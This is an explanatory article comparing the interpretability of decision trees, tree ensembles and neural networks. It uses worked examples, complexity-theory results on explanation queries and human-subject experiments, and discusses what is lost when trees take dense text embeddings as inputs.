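# Why decision trees are easier to interpret than neural networks, and what is lost when their inputs are dense embeddings

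## How a decision tree and a neural network reach a decision

A decision tree classifies a case by putting it through a chain of simple tests, such as whether a patient is over 40. A neural network does the same job by passing the case's numbers through layers of weighted sums. Both learn from labelled examples. Programmers usually consider the tree easier to understand. *Decision Trees*, the guide to trees in the widely used Python library scikit-learn, lists "simple to understand and to interpret" first among their advantages and gives neural networks as its example of a black box.

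This comparison assumes that the inputs mean something to a person, as age does. But text and images now often reach a model as a dense embedding, a learned list of several hundred numbers, and usually nobody can say what a given number measures. A tree trained on an embedding still produces a short chain of tests, so a person can follow its steps without being able to say what they are about.

### Growing a tree from eight messages

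*On the Power of Decision Trees in Auto-Regressive Language Modeling* (Gan, Poggio and colleagues, 2024) defines a tree in the usual way. Each internal node tests one input against a fixed threshold, which is called a threshold split. A case starts at the top node, the root, and goes left or right at each node depending on which side of the threshold its value falls, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. The size of the tree is its number of leaves, and its depth is the number of tests on the longest path from root to leaf.

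This example uses eight invented email messages, five ordinary and three spam. Each message has two features, the number of links and the number of times the word "free" appears. These are named features, meaning inputs that make sense without reference to the model.

| Message | Links | Uses of "free" | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | ordinary |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | ordinary |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | ordinary |
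| 4 | 1 | 2 | ordinary |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | ordinary |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | spam |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | spam |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | spam |

Training works from the root down. At each node the algorithm tries every input with every useful threshold and keeps the split that leaves the two resulting groups as pure as possible. A common measure is the Gini impurity, H = Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ), where pₖ is the share of the group that belongs to class k. With two classes, H is 0 for a group of one class and 0.5 for an even mix. The score of a split is the impurity of its two groups, weighted by how many cases each receives:

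G = (n_left / n) × H(left) + (n_right / n) × H(right)

Before any split, the eight messages have an impurity of 5/8 × 3/8 + 3/8 × 5/8 = 0.469. Two candidate splits compare as follows.

- Links ≤ 2. The left group is messages 1 to 4, all ordinary, so H = 0. The right group has one ordinary message and three spam, so H = 1/4 × 3/4 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 0.375. The score is 4/8 × 0 + 4/8 × 0.375 = 0.188.
- Uses of "free" ≤ 0.5. The left group is messages 1, 2 and 5, all ordinary, so H = 0. The right group has two ordinary and three spam, so H = 2/5 × 3/5 + 3/5 × 2/5 = 0.48. The score is 3/8 × 0 + 5/8 × 0.48 = 0.30.

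The lower score wins, and none of the other six possible splits beats 0.188. The algorithm then repeats the search inside each impure group. Among messages 5 to 8, the test on "free" separates the one ordinary message perfectly, and training stops with a tree of depth 2 and three leaves:

```
links ≤ 2?
  yes: ordinary
  no:  uses of "free" ≤ 0.5?
         yes: ordinary
         no:  spam
```

A decision tree trained on real data can be small. For the classic iris data set, scikit-learn prints a depth-2 tree that sorts flowers into three species by petal width alone, with thresholds at 0.80 and 1.75 centimetres.

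The method is greedy, meaning that it takes the best split at each node without checking whether a worse split now would allow a better tree later. Practical software uses this method because finding the best possible tree is NP-complete. A small change in the data can also produce a very different tree. Without message 6 in the table, a different root, links ≤ 4.5, separates the remaining seven messages perfectly, so the new tree has one test and doesn't use "free". *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (Breiman, 2001) reports the same effect on real data, where removing a random 2 to 3% of the training data could give a quite different tree with almost the same error. The tree a person reads is therefore one of several that fit the data about equally well.

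### The same message in a network

Suppose a ninth message has 5 links and 2 uses of "free". Its 5 links exceed the tree's first threshold of 2, so it goes right. Its 2 uses of "free" exceed the second threshold of 0.5, so it goes right again and is classified as spam. Those two comparisons are the whole computation, and *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (2026) treats such a path as the explanation of the prediction. A message with one link would have stopped after the first test, so the tree would not have used its count of "free".

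A small network for the same task has two inputs, one hidden layer of three units, and an output. Each hidden unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative, a step called the rectified linear unit (ReLU). Training would normally set the weights, but the round numbers below also classify all eight messages correctly.

```
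h1 = max(0,  0.6×5 + 0.5×2 − 1.2) = 2.8
h2 = max(0, −0.4×5 + 0.9×2 + 0.3) = 0.1
h3 = max(0,  0.5×5 − 0.8×2 − 0.4) = 0.5

score = 1.0×2.8 − 1.0×0.1 − 1.2×0.5 − 0.5 = 1.6
```

A score above zero means spam, so the two models give the same result. The network used nine multiplications, while the tree used two comparisons. The bigger difference is that both of the network's inputs feed into all three units, which all feed into the score.

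Suppose the message had a sixth link. The tree takes the same path, because 5 and 6 are both above the threshold of 2. In the network, h1 rises to 3.4, which adds 0.6 to the score; h2 falls to zero, which adds 0.1; and h3 rises to 1.0, which subtracts 0.6. The score rises from 1.6 to 1.7, and explaining the change means adding up three effects that nearly cancel.

A patient person can still do this arithmetic, but it is harder to say what the results mean. The second unit's value rises with each "free" and falls with each link, and English has no word for that quantity. With three units, a person can make up a description for each. But they probably can't describe every unit by inspection in a network with thousands of units in dozens of layers, where each layer computes on the unnamed outputs of the one before.

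### Why a forest does not read like a tree

A single tree is seldom the most accurate choice, so practitioners often use a tree ensemble, which combines the outputs of many trees. A random forest grows each tree on a random resample of the training data and considers only a random subset of the inputs at each split. It then combines the trees' outputs by taking the most common class for classification or the average for a numerical prediction. Gradient boosting grows trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the remaining errors of the earlier trees.

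Forests can be much more accurate than single trees. Breiman compared the two on ten data sets. Forests reduced the error from 12.4% to 3.4% on handwritten letters and from 5.9% to 2.9% on breast cancer, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes. He graded single trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction.

*Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) compares a single tree with a boosted ensemble at predicting household income from a large American survey. The single tree had four leaves and could be explained in four sentences. It accounted for 28% of the variation in income among people outside the training data (an R² of 0.28). The ensemble, with 500 trees of depth 6, reached an R² of 0.55. Each of those trees can have 2⁶ = 64 leaves, so writing out the ensemble could take up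 to 32,000 sentences.

Combining trees into an ensemble also makes a decision harder to follow. In a single tree one path determines the answer, while in an ensemble every tree contributes a path and the answer depends on how they add up. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) converts forests into single trees that give exactly the same output for every possible input. The forests were small, with ten trees of depth 3 and an average of 51 leaves in total over six data sets. The smallest equivalent single tree averaged 227 leaves, and for the breast cancer data it had 890. Much of this added size contributed little to accuracy. Removing splits with no training example on one side cut the shallowest equivalent trees from an average of 567 leaves to 33, while average accuracy fell only from 0.804 to 0.803.

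So an ensemble often contains a readable model that does nearly as well. Liu and colleagues extracted ten rules from their 500 trees and kept an R² of 0.50. In *Beyond Point Prediction*, Mairhöfer, Szymczak and colleagues (2026) built one small tree from the splits of a forest. Across 21 benchmark data sets, the inputs used by their trees varied far less between resamples than those used by ordinary trees, though accuracy was slightly lower. However, these simpler models replace the original ensemble. The ten rules explain their own predictions, but not those of the 500 trees where the two disagree. The number of trees also matters. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) proves that a computer can efficiently find several kinds of explanation when the ensemble has few trees.

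### How a text becomes a dense embedding

A tree needs its input as a fixed list of numbers, and text can be turned into such a list in more than one way. The oldest is to count words. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, represent a word by how often other words occur near it in Wikipedia. "Cherry" occurs near "pie" 442 times and near "computer" twice; for "information" the counts are 5 and 3,325. A threshold split works well on such a list. The test "pie > 50" separates "cherry" and "strawberry" from "digital" and "information", and the reason is easy to see. The drawback is that the list is long, with one entry for each word in the vocabulary (often 10,000 to 50,000), and nearly all the entries are zero.

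A dense embedding is much shorter. Jurafsky and Martin give a range of 50 to 1,000 numbers for word embeddings. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) gives a few hundred to a few thousand, almost none of them zero, for models that embed whole passages. The numbers are coordinates that together give a text its position, and texts with similar meanings should be close together.

The word2vec method shows how a program can learn such lists from raw text. It starts by giving every word random coordinates. Then it goes through the text, and for each word w with a real neighbour c it also draws a few random "noise" words n₁, n₂ and so on. It adjusts the coordinates to reduce the loss

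L = −log σ(c·w) − Σ log σ(−nᵢ·w)

Here c·w is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Reducing L moves the vector for "apricot" towards the one for "jam" and away from the one for a noise word such as "Tolstoy". Each coordinate enters the formula only as part of these dot products, so nothing in training ties a coordinate to a particular subject. Jurafsky and Martin warn that the resulting dimensions lack "a clear interpretation".

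Newer models embed whole passages and take context into account. *EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) describes a small Google model with 308 million parameters. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its 24 transformer layers then revise each token's vector based on the other tokens, and the model averages the resulting vectors into one list of 768 numbers. Two further matrix multiplications expand that list to 3,072 numbers and reduce it back to 768. Minimizing one of the main training losses raises the cosine similarity, x·y / (|x||y|), between a query and a passage that answers it, and lowers it for passages that do not.

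The output is a list of numbers, so you can train a tree on it. Gan and colleagues did something similar with a simpler method. They trained trees to predict the next word from a weighted average of the word vectors in a passage.

### What "transparent" can mean

The claim that the tree is more interpretable than the network is vague, because a model can be interpretable in several respects. Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers used "interpretability" without defining it, and distinguished three senses in which a model can be transparent.

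A whole model has *simulatability* if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. The eight-message tree easily meets this standard, and the three-unit network also meets it if the person has a pencil. Lipton noted that a tree can be enormous even when any one path through it is short, so whether it is simulatable may depend on whether we consider its total size or the length of a path.

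Gan and colleagues prove that a decision tree needs at least 2ⁿ leaves to compute the parity of n bits, that is, whether the number of ones is odd. For 20 bits that is over a million leaves, though each path has only 20 tests. A network with one hidden layer of 20 ReLU units can also compute parity. It adds up the bits to get s, computes max(0, s), max(0, s − 1) and so on up to max(0, s − 19), and combines them with weights 1, −2, +2, −2 and so on, so the output alternates between 0 and 1 as s grows. Most people would find the network easier to understand. Cases like this are behind Lipton's warning that deep trees can be less transparent than compact neural networks. In his view, no model family is inherently interpretable, because any model can become too large to understand.

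*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. One can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but there was no comparable guarantee for deep networks when Lipton wrote. Trees fall somewhere between, because their greedy training procedure is easy to state and check by hand, but deleting one of the eight messages produced a different tree.

*Decomposability* requires that each part of the model, including each input, have an intuitive explanation. Lipton's example is a node that stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Trees owe their reputation for interpretability to this property. In the 1970s Breiman showed a meeting of Colorado judges a large tree about delays in criminal trials, which included a split on District N, where cases took longer. On his way out, Breiman heard one judge tell another that he had known the people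 in District N were dragging their feet. The judge could use that split without statistics because he already knew what District N was.

Even simple models can fail this condition. Decomposability requires individually interpretable inputs, which in Lipton's words rules out "highly engineered or anonymous features". Lipton points out that deep networks tend to work on raw or lightly processed inputs, while a linear model often needs heavily engineered ones to match their accuracy, and so loses decomposability. A tree on top of EmbeddingGemma loses it in a similar way. One of its paths might be "coordinate 212 ≤ 0.031, coordinate 57 > −0.118, therefore spam". Anyone can check those two comparisons, so given the 768 numbers the tree is as easy to simulate as before. But coordinate 212 is anonymous until somebody finds out what it tracks, and computing it from the message by hand would mean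 working through a network of 308 million parameters.

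## What complexity theory proves about explaining trees and networks

Simulatability depends on how much a person can work through in a reasonable time, which varies from person to person. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) instead considers how much computation it takes to answer questions about a model's decisions. It counts one class of models as more interpretable than another if answering these questions takes less computation, and proves that, by this measure, decision trees are more interpretable than neural networks.

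### Four questions about a decision

Barceló and colleagues study models whose inputs and output are each yes or no, written as 1 or 0. The eight-message spam tree takes this form if its two inputs are "more than two links" and "contains 'free'". It outputs spam when both are 1, and ordinary otherwise.

An explainability query is a question about what a model M does with an input x. The examples below use an ordinary message that has four links and doesn't contain the word "free".

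- *Minimum change required.* Is there an input that differs from x in at most k places and gets a different output? For this message the answer is yes with k = 1, because adding "free" makes it spam.
- *Minimum sufficient reason.* A sufficient reason is a set of input values that fixes the output whatever the other inputs are. Does x have one with at most k values? Here the absence of "free" is a sufficient reason of size 1, since no number of links could make the message spam.
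- *Checking a sufficient reason.* Do the values in a given set fix the output?
- *Counting completions.* If we fix some inputs and leave the rest open, how many ways of filling in the rest give output 1? If we know only that a message has more than two links, there are two completions, and one of them is spam.

Computer scientists sort such questions into complexity classes. A question is in polynomial time (PTIME) if some algorithm answers it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the model and input. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer. The hardest of these are NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for them. coNP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a counterexample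 in polynomial time. #P contains problems of counting solutions. Σ₂ᵖ contains all of NP, along with questions of whether some choice works in every case, for which even checking a proposed choice can be hard.

Formally, one class of models is strictly more interpretable than another for a given query if the query is in complexity class K₁ for the first and K₂-hard for the second, where K₁ is strictly smaller than K₂. The claim that K₁ is smaller usually depends on an assumption, such as P ≠ NP, that nearly everyone in the field accepts.

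Barceló and colleagues compared three kinds of model. A perceptron is a linear model that compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. A multilayer perceptron adds hidden layers of ReLU units. A free binary decision diagram is like a decision tree, except that several branches may lead into the same node. No path may test the same input twice. Every yes-or-no decision tree is such a diagram, so any problem that is easy for the diagrams is also easy for trees.

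| Query | Decision diagrams, including trees | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | PTIME | PTIME | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | PTIME | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | PTIME | PTIME | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | PTIME | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The diagrams are easier than the multilayer networks in every row. Whether they are also easier than linear models depends on the query. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is easier for a linear model, while counting is easier for a tree. Counting is also more manageable for linear models than the table shows, because an algorithm can quickly approximate the count for a perceptron. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can do this for a multilayer network.

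### Why the smallest change is easy to find in a tree

Every input ends at one leaf, so changing the output means moving the input to a leaf of the other class. To reach a particular leaf, the input must pass every test on the path to it. No path tests the same feature twice, so flipping one feature fixes one failed test without affecting the others on the path. The fewest flips needed to reach a leaf is therefore the number of tests on its path that the input currently fails. The algorithm counts the failed tests for each leaf of the other class and takes the smallest count.

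The path to the spam tree's only spam leaf requires more than two links and the word "free". A message with neither fails both tests, so its minimum change is 2. The message with four links fails only the test on "free", so its minimum change is 1.

A tree has only one path to each leaf, so finding the fewest features that must change to switch an input's class takes little time. A decision diagram can have exponentially many paths, because branches merge. Barceló and colleagues handle that case by working upwards from the leaves. A leaf of the other class gets the value 0, and a leaf of the current class gets infinity. At each node, the algorithm adds 1 to the value of the branch that the input does not currently take, then keeps the smaller of the two branch values. The value at the root is the fewest changes needed, and the running time is proportional to the size of the diagram.

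Two of the other queries are easy for similar reasons. To check a sufficient reason, we delete every branch that contradicts the fixed values and see whether all the remaining leaves have the same class. To count completions, we add up counts from the leaves to the root.

### Why it is hard in a network

A network has no leaves to check one by one. Barceló and colleagues proved that any other shortcut that always works would also solve a famous hard problem.

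The proof starts from the fact that ReLU units can compute logical operations. If x is 0 or 1, then max(0, 1 − x) computes "not x". With m such inputs, max(0, x₁ + … + xₘ − (m − 1)) computes "and", because it is 1 if all of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. "Or" follows from these two, because "x or y" is the same as "not (not x and not y)". A modest number of units can therefore compute any logical formula.

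Suppose a museum has rooms joined by corridors, and a guard in a room can watch every corridor that leads out of it. Deciding whether k guards can watch all the corridors is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete. We can build a network with one input per room, set to 1 if the room has a guard. For each corridor, the network computes whether there is a guard at one end or the other, and it outputs 1 if this is true of every corridor.

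With no guards, the output is 0. Flipping an input to 1 puts a guard in that room, so the minimum number of flips that changes the output equals the minimum number of guards needed to watch every corridor. For three rooms joined in a triangle, one guard always leaves a corridor unwatched and two are enough, so the minimum is two flips. With 100 rooms, there are about 10³⁰ ways to place guards, and nobody knows a method that finds the minimum quickly for every floor plan.

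The result concerns the worst case. Some trained networks may be much easier to analyse than one built to encode a hard problem, and Barceló and colleagues list this focus on worst cases as a limitation of their work. They also found that the standard complexity classes do not distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because the queries are already hard with a few layers. Using a finer scale of difficulty and a further unproved assumption, they showed that finding the minimum change is harder in networks with 36 layers than in networks with 6, provided that the weights have few digits.

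### Some functions need enormous trees

The theorems measure difficulty against the size of the model, and a tree can be far larger than a network that computes the same function. Suppose the museum has m corridors and no two of them share a room. The network needs only a few units per corridor, but a tree needs at least 2ᵐ leaves. The tests along any path to an output of 1 must establish that every corridor has a guard. There are 2ᵐ ways to place exactly one guard on each corridor, and no two of these placements can end at the same leaf. Finding the smallest change in this tree counts as easy because the time it takes is proportional to the tree's size, but that size grows exponentially with m.

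Parity is a cleaner case. Gan and colleagues give a short proof that a decision tree needs 2ⁿ leaves to compute the parity of n bits. Suppose some path reaches its leaf without testing all n bits. If we take an input that follows this path and flip one of the untested bits, the new input follows the same path and gets the same output. But flipping one bit always changes the parity, so one of the two outputs is wrong. Every path must therefore test all n bits, so only one input can reach each leaf. Since there are 2ⁿ inputs, the tree needs 2ⁿ leaves.

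Decision diagrams avoid this growth by merging branches. A diagram needs at most two nodes per bit, one for an even number of ones so far and one for an odd number, so 20 bits require only 39 test nodes. The queries that are easy for trees remain easy for this much smaller model.

### Tests on a path that do not matter

People usually explain a tree's decision by reading out the path. The path is always a sufficient reason, since any input that passes the same tests reaches the same leaf. But it may be longer than necessary.

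An alarm that rings if any of n doors is open computes the logical "or" of n inputs. A decision tree for this function tests the doors one at a time until it finds an open one. If there are five doors and only the last one tested is open, the path is "door 1 closed, door 2 closed, door 3 closed, door 4 closed, door 5 open, therefore ring". The open door is a sufficient reason by itself, so the four closed doors are irrelevant. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, proved that any tree computing the "or" of n inputs has a path that tests all n inputs when one is enough to explain the result. This holds for every testing order, and even for the smallest possible tree.

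The spam tree has the same flaw. It classifies a message with four links and no "free" as ordinary after testing whether it has more than two links and whether it contains "free". The absence of "free" is enough, because messages with two or fewer links are ordinary anyway.

Izza and colleagues looked for such redundancy in trees trained on public data sets. On average, 32.1% of paths contained at least one unnecessary feature in trees built with Interpretable AI, a tool designed to produce readable trees, and 46.9% did in trees built with ITI, an older program. Deep trees could have much more redundancy. On a set of thyroid data, one path had 40 tests, although five or six features were enough to fix the prediction. In several published trees from programs that search for optimal sparse trees, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant. All 24 example trees they took from textbooks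 and other publications had at least one redundant path, including the tree in the first figure of the book that introduced CART, a standard method for growing trees.

In *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, Marques-Silva (2023) concluded that the intrinsic interpretability of trees is a myth if interpretability means short explanations without redundant parts. Izza and colleagues point out that redundancy matters in practice because a doctor who reads an unnecessary condition may pay less attention to the symptoms that decided the case.

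However, the same research also shows an advantage of trees over networks. A redundant path is still a correct explanation, and a computer can shorten it quickly. The algorithm drops one feature from the path, checks whether the remaining ones still fix the output, and puts the feature back if they do not. After it has tried every feature, none of those left can be removed. For the trees from Interpretable AI, this took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree, while training took an average of 70 seconds per data set. For a network, just checking whether a set of features fixes the output is coNP-complete. The redundancy results are therefore a good reason not to treat the path as the best available explanation, but trees are still easier to explain than networks.

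### Finding the shortest reason

The shortening algorithm returns a sufficient reason from which no feature can be removed, but a different set of features might give a shorter one. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a tree that recognises Cattleya orchids by four features: fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers, and sympodial growth, in which each new shoot starts from the base of an older one. For a plant with all four, the path lists all four. Fragrant flowers and sympodial growth together are one sufficient reason. Another is the combination of one or two leaves, large flowers and sympodial growth, which is longer even though no feature can be removed from it.

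Trees do badly at finding the shortest sufficient reason. Barceló and colleagues proved this query NP-complete by encoding another hard problem in a tree. Suppose some employees in a company brief others, with no briefing in a circle. The problem is to choose k employees so that everyone else has a briefer among them. The tree asks whether each employee has heard the news, always asking about an employee before that person's briefers. When it finds someone who has not heard, it checks that person's briefers and outputs 1 if any of them has. It also outputs 1 if everyone has heard. For the input in which everyone has heard, a sufficient reason of size k is exactly a group of k employees that solves the problem.

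This limitation is mild when the reasons are short. A computer can try every set of k features and check each in polynomial time. With 30 features and k = 3, that is 4,060 checks. The exponent in the running time grows with k. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a standard assumption, no algorithm can avoid this growth.

A tree's decision can also have too many sufficient reasons for a person to read. For one image of a handwritten digit, Audemard and colleagues counted 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons for a single tree's decision, and some had few pixels in common. A person who sees one learns little about the rest. They therefore proposed computing the features that appear in every reason and those that appear in none, which takes only polynomial time. It is easier to explain what would have to change to reverse a decision. Each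 such explanation corresponds to a path to a leaf of the other class, so a tree has no more of them than it has leaves, and a computer can list them all.

### Many trees are as hard as a network

These advantages hold for single trees but not for tree ensembles that classify by voting. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* shows that for these ensembles, finding the minimum change is NP-complete, finding the minimum sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, checking a reason is coNP-complete and counting completions is #P-complete. All four results match the multilayer perceptron column of the table above. By this measure, a forest is no more interpretable than a neural network, which is consistent with the F that Breiman gave forests for interpretability.

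Explaining a forest can be hard even when its trees are very small, as the museum problem shows. For each of m corridors, build a tree with at most two tests that votes yes if there is a guard at either end. Then add m − 1 trees that always vote no. The forest now has 2m − 1 trees, so a majority is m votes, and the forest outputs yes only if every corridor has a guard. Finding the smallest input change that turns a no into a yes again means finding the smallest number of guards. Ordyniak and colleagues proved that in ensembles of small trees it is hard even to find a reason from which nothing can be removed, a task that takes a fraction of a second in a single tree.

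Using few trees makes explanations easier to compute. An input lands in one leaf of each tree, so an algorithm can check every combination of leaves and the tests that lead to them. Three trees with 64 leaves each have 64³ = 262,144 combinations, which a computer can search easily. The 500 trees of depth 6 that Liu and colleagues trained on household incomes could have 64⁵⁰⁰, a number with more than 900 digits. For a fixed number of trees, all the queries take polynomial time except finding a minimum sufficient reason, which is already hard for one tree. If the goal is to compute explanations, a few deep trees are therefore better than many shallow ones. Limiting the number of models doesn't give the same benefit for linear models, because checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete even for an ensemble of two.

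### Renaming the inputs changes nothing

Barceló and colleagues do not claim that theirs is the right definition of interpretability, and they note that most definitions refer to people. Their definition also has a more specific limitation for trees on embeddings, because none of its queries depends on what an input stands for. The inputs are simply positions 1 to n in a list.

If we replace "more than two links" in the spam tree with "coordinate 212 > 0.031" and "contains 'free'" with "coordinate 57 > −0.118", the new tree has the same minimum changes, the same sufficient reasons and the same redundant path. Shuffling the columns of the data and relabeling the tests to match would also change only the labels in the answers. The theorems cover only how tractable a model's logic is, so they apply equally well when its inputs are meaningless.

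The answers are much less useful after the renaming, however. With named features, the smallest change that makes a spam message ordinary might be to delete the word "free", which the sender can do. With an embedding, it might be to lower coordinate 57 below −0.118. A computer finds this change just as quickly, and the answer is just as correct. But no obvious edit to a message lowers coordinate 57 and leaves the other 767 alone, and there may be no message at all whose embedding is the resulting list of numbers.

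We could instead ask for the smallest change to the words of the message. The model is then the embedding network and the tree together, so the results for networks apply. Barceló and colleagues define a multilayer perceptron so that its last step compares one computed number with a threshold, and a tree with one threshold split does the same to one coordinate of the embedding. So if a ReLU network produces the embedding, finding the smallest change to the original inputs is NP-hard even when the tree has only one test.

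## What people can do with trees and networks in experiments

Complexity theory measures how many steps a computer needs to answer questions about a model. People are slower, lose their place and make arithmetic mistakes, so several research groups have measured how well people could use small models.

### Working through a model by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, paid 1,000 people to work through a decision tree, a neural network and a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. They analysed the answers of the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried to answer correctly.

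Slack and colleagues trained the models on four invented data sets so that participants couldn't use what they already knew about a subject. Each data set had two, three or five inputs, called a, b, c, d and e, and the output was yes or no. Every model classified its test data perfectly, so the models people compared were equally accurate on that data.

Participants got the tree as a flow chart and the logistic regression as a worksheet. Each line of the worksheet gave an input and its weight, with a blank for the product. Participants added up the products and put the total into a formula, which they could type into Google. For the network, they got the same kind of worksheet for every unit, with one page per layer. The paper describes a single hidden layer of three ReLU units, but the worksheet it reproduces has two such layers. With two inputs, that worksheet requires 18 multiplications.

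In the first task, simulation, participants had to find the model's output for a given input. In the second, the "what if" task, the researchers changed one input slightly, for example from a = −85 to a = −89, and asked for the new output. For the regression and the network, participants could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. The change reversed the model's answer in half of the cases, so a person who guessed would be right about 50% of the time on either task.

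| Correct answers out of 930 | Tree | Logistic regression | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| "What if" | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both tasks | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

Participants did significantly better with the tree than with the other two models on every measure. Their simulation scores did not differ significantly between the regression and the network, perhaps because the worksheets for those two models were so similar. On the "what if" task, their score with the network was not significantly better than guessing after the researchers corrected for the number of statistical tests.

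Of the 556 people who did the network's arithmetic correctly, only 337 (61%) also answered the "what if" question about a changed input correctly. Of the 717 who simulated the tree correctly, 594 (83%) did. This fits the earlier spam example, where one extra link changed all three hidden units and the effects nearly cancelled.

However, the display probably accounts for some of the gap. A person with the flow chart could answer the second question by tracing it again, while a person with the network had to estimate the effect or redo the sums without a worksheet. Participants spent much less time on the "what if" task with all three models. Slack and colleagues inferred that people were reasoning about the change instead of running the model again. For the tree, the shorter time could also mean that people did run it again, because tracing a flow chart a second time is quick.

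### Counting operations

Slack and colleagues also counted the operations that each model performed on each input. Each test in a tree takes about three operations: looking up the input, checking whether the node is a leaf, and making the comparison. In their example tree, a case that reached a leaf at depth 5 took 17 operations, and one that reached a leaf at depth 10 took 32.

People took longer as the number of operations rose. Their accuracy also clearly fell with trees, but showed no clear trend with the regression or the network, whose operation counts covered narrower ranges. Some people needed more than 30 minutes to simulate a network. Participants consistently failed with the largest networks, and Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than about 100 operations. But they didn't test trees or regressions of that size, so the failures could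 be due to the number of operations or to something else about networks.

The paper also notes that some people may not have understood the worksheets, and that a survey error removed two of the eight inputs for the trees on one data set. The researchers treat the two tasks as a minimum standard. If people can't do them, we shouldn't call the model interpretable, but success shows only that people can do these tasks. As an example of a practical use, they describe a defence attorney who wants to check that a computer calculated a client's risk score correctly, and to argue about how small changes in the facts would affect it.

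### Predicting what a controller will do

Other experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error a rule, called a policy, for choosing actions that earn a reward. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) trained policies to balance a pole on a moving cart. They gave 15 people a tree, a network and a decision list, which is a tree where one branch of every test leads straight to an answer. For each policy, participants predicted the action in five situations, then rated how interpretable and usable the policy was.

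The researchers simplified the network by reducing its weights to binary values and leaving out the activation functions. Participants still rated the tree and the list significantly higher and finished significantly faster with both (p < 0.0001 for each comparison). When they saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have abandoned the task. The sample was small, with fifteen people, and the researchers compared ratings and times, not the accuracy of the predictions. But because they simplified the network, the comparison probably understates how much harder a real one is to use.

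A readable tree also works well for pole balancing. Silva and colleagues trained trees with gradual splits and then converted these into ordinary threshold splits. The conversion lowered the average reward only from 500 to 499.5 on the pole task, but from 97.9 to −88 on a simulated moon landing. The study shows that people can use a small tree when one is available, but a small tree may not be able to represent a good policy for a harder task.

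In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022) tested how the way a policy is presented affects people's predictions of its actions. They recruited 231 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Participants watched a one-minute video and predicted the car's next actions in four short clips. They then made predictions again with an explanation of the policy in one of four formats: a tree diagram, a text description, a simplified text with indentation, or a program made of if-else statements. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) explain in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* that the same tree can generate all four formats. The experiment therefore compares ways of presenting a tree's logic and does not include a neural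 network for comparison.

The researchers estimated by regression that people with the tree diagram got 1.3 more of the four predictions right than people with the simplified text, and 1.1 more than people with the basic text. Yet participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the diagram. People with little background in computer science also predicted better with the simplified text than with the diagram, and one participant called the program "functionally useless".

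People can prefer an explanation that helps them less, which is a reason to be careful with ratings, including those that Silva and colleagues collected. But their finding does not rest on ratings alone, because participants were also faster with the tree.

### Tree size, depth and layout

An experiment in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) suggests that the length of the path through a tree matters most for questions about one case, while the total size matters more for understanding the whole tree. The data set described 101 animals by familiar features, such as whether they have feathers or lay eggs. The survey had 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves. Of the 69 respondents, who were researchers, students and other computing specialists, 52 completed it.

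| Task | Correct answers | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Explain what would have to change to put it in another class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Find the unusual property of some members of a class, such as birds that do not fly | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

The second task resembles the minimum-change query from complexity theory, which a computer can answer quickly for any tree. People made more mistakes on it than on classification. They also took longer, partly because it required more clicks. Training also helped. On this task, respondents with a doctorate in data mining were right 96% of the time, compared with 83% for students. On the search for unusual properties, the figures were 89% and 64%.

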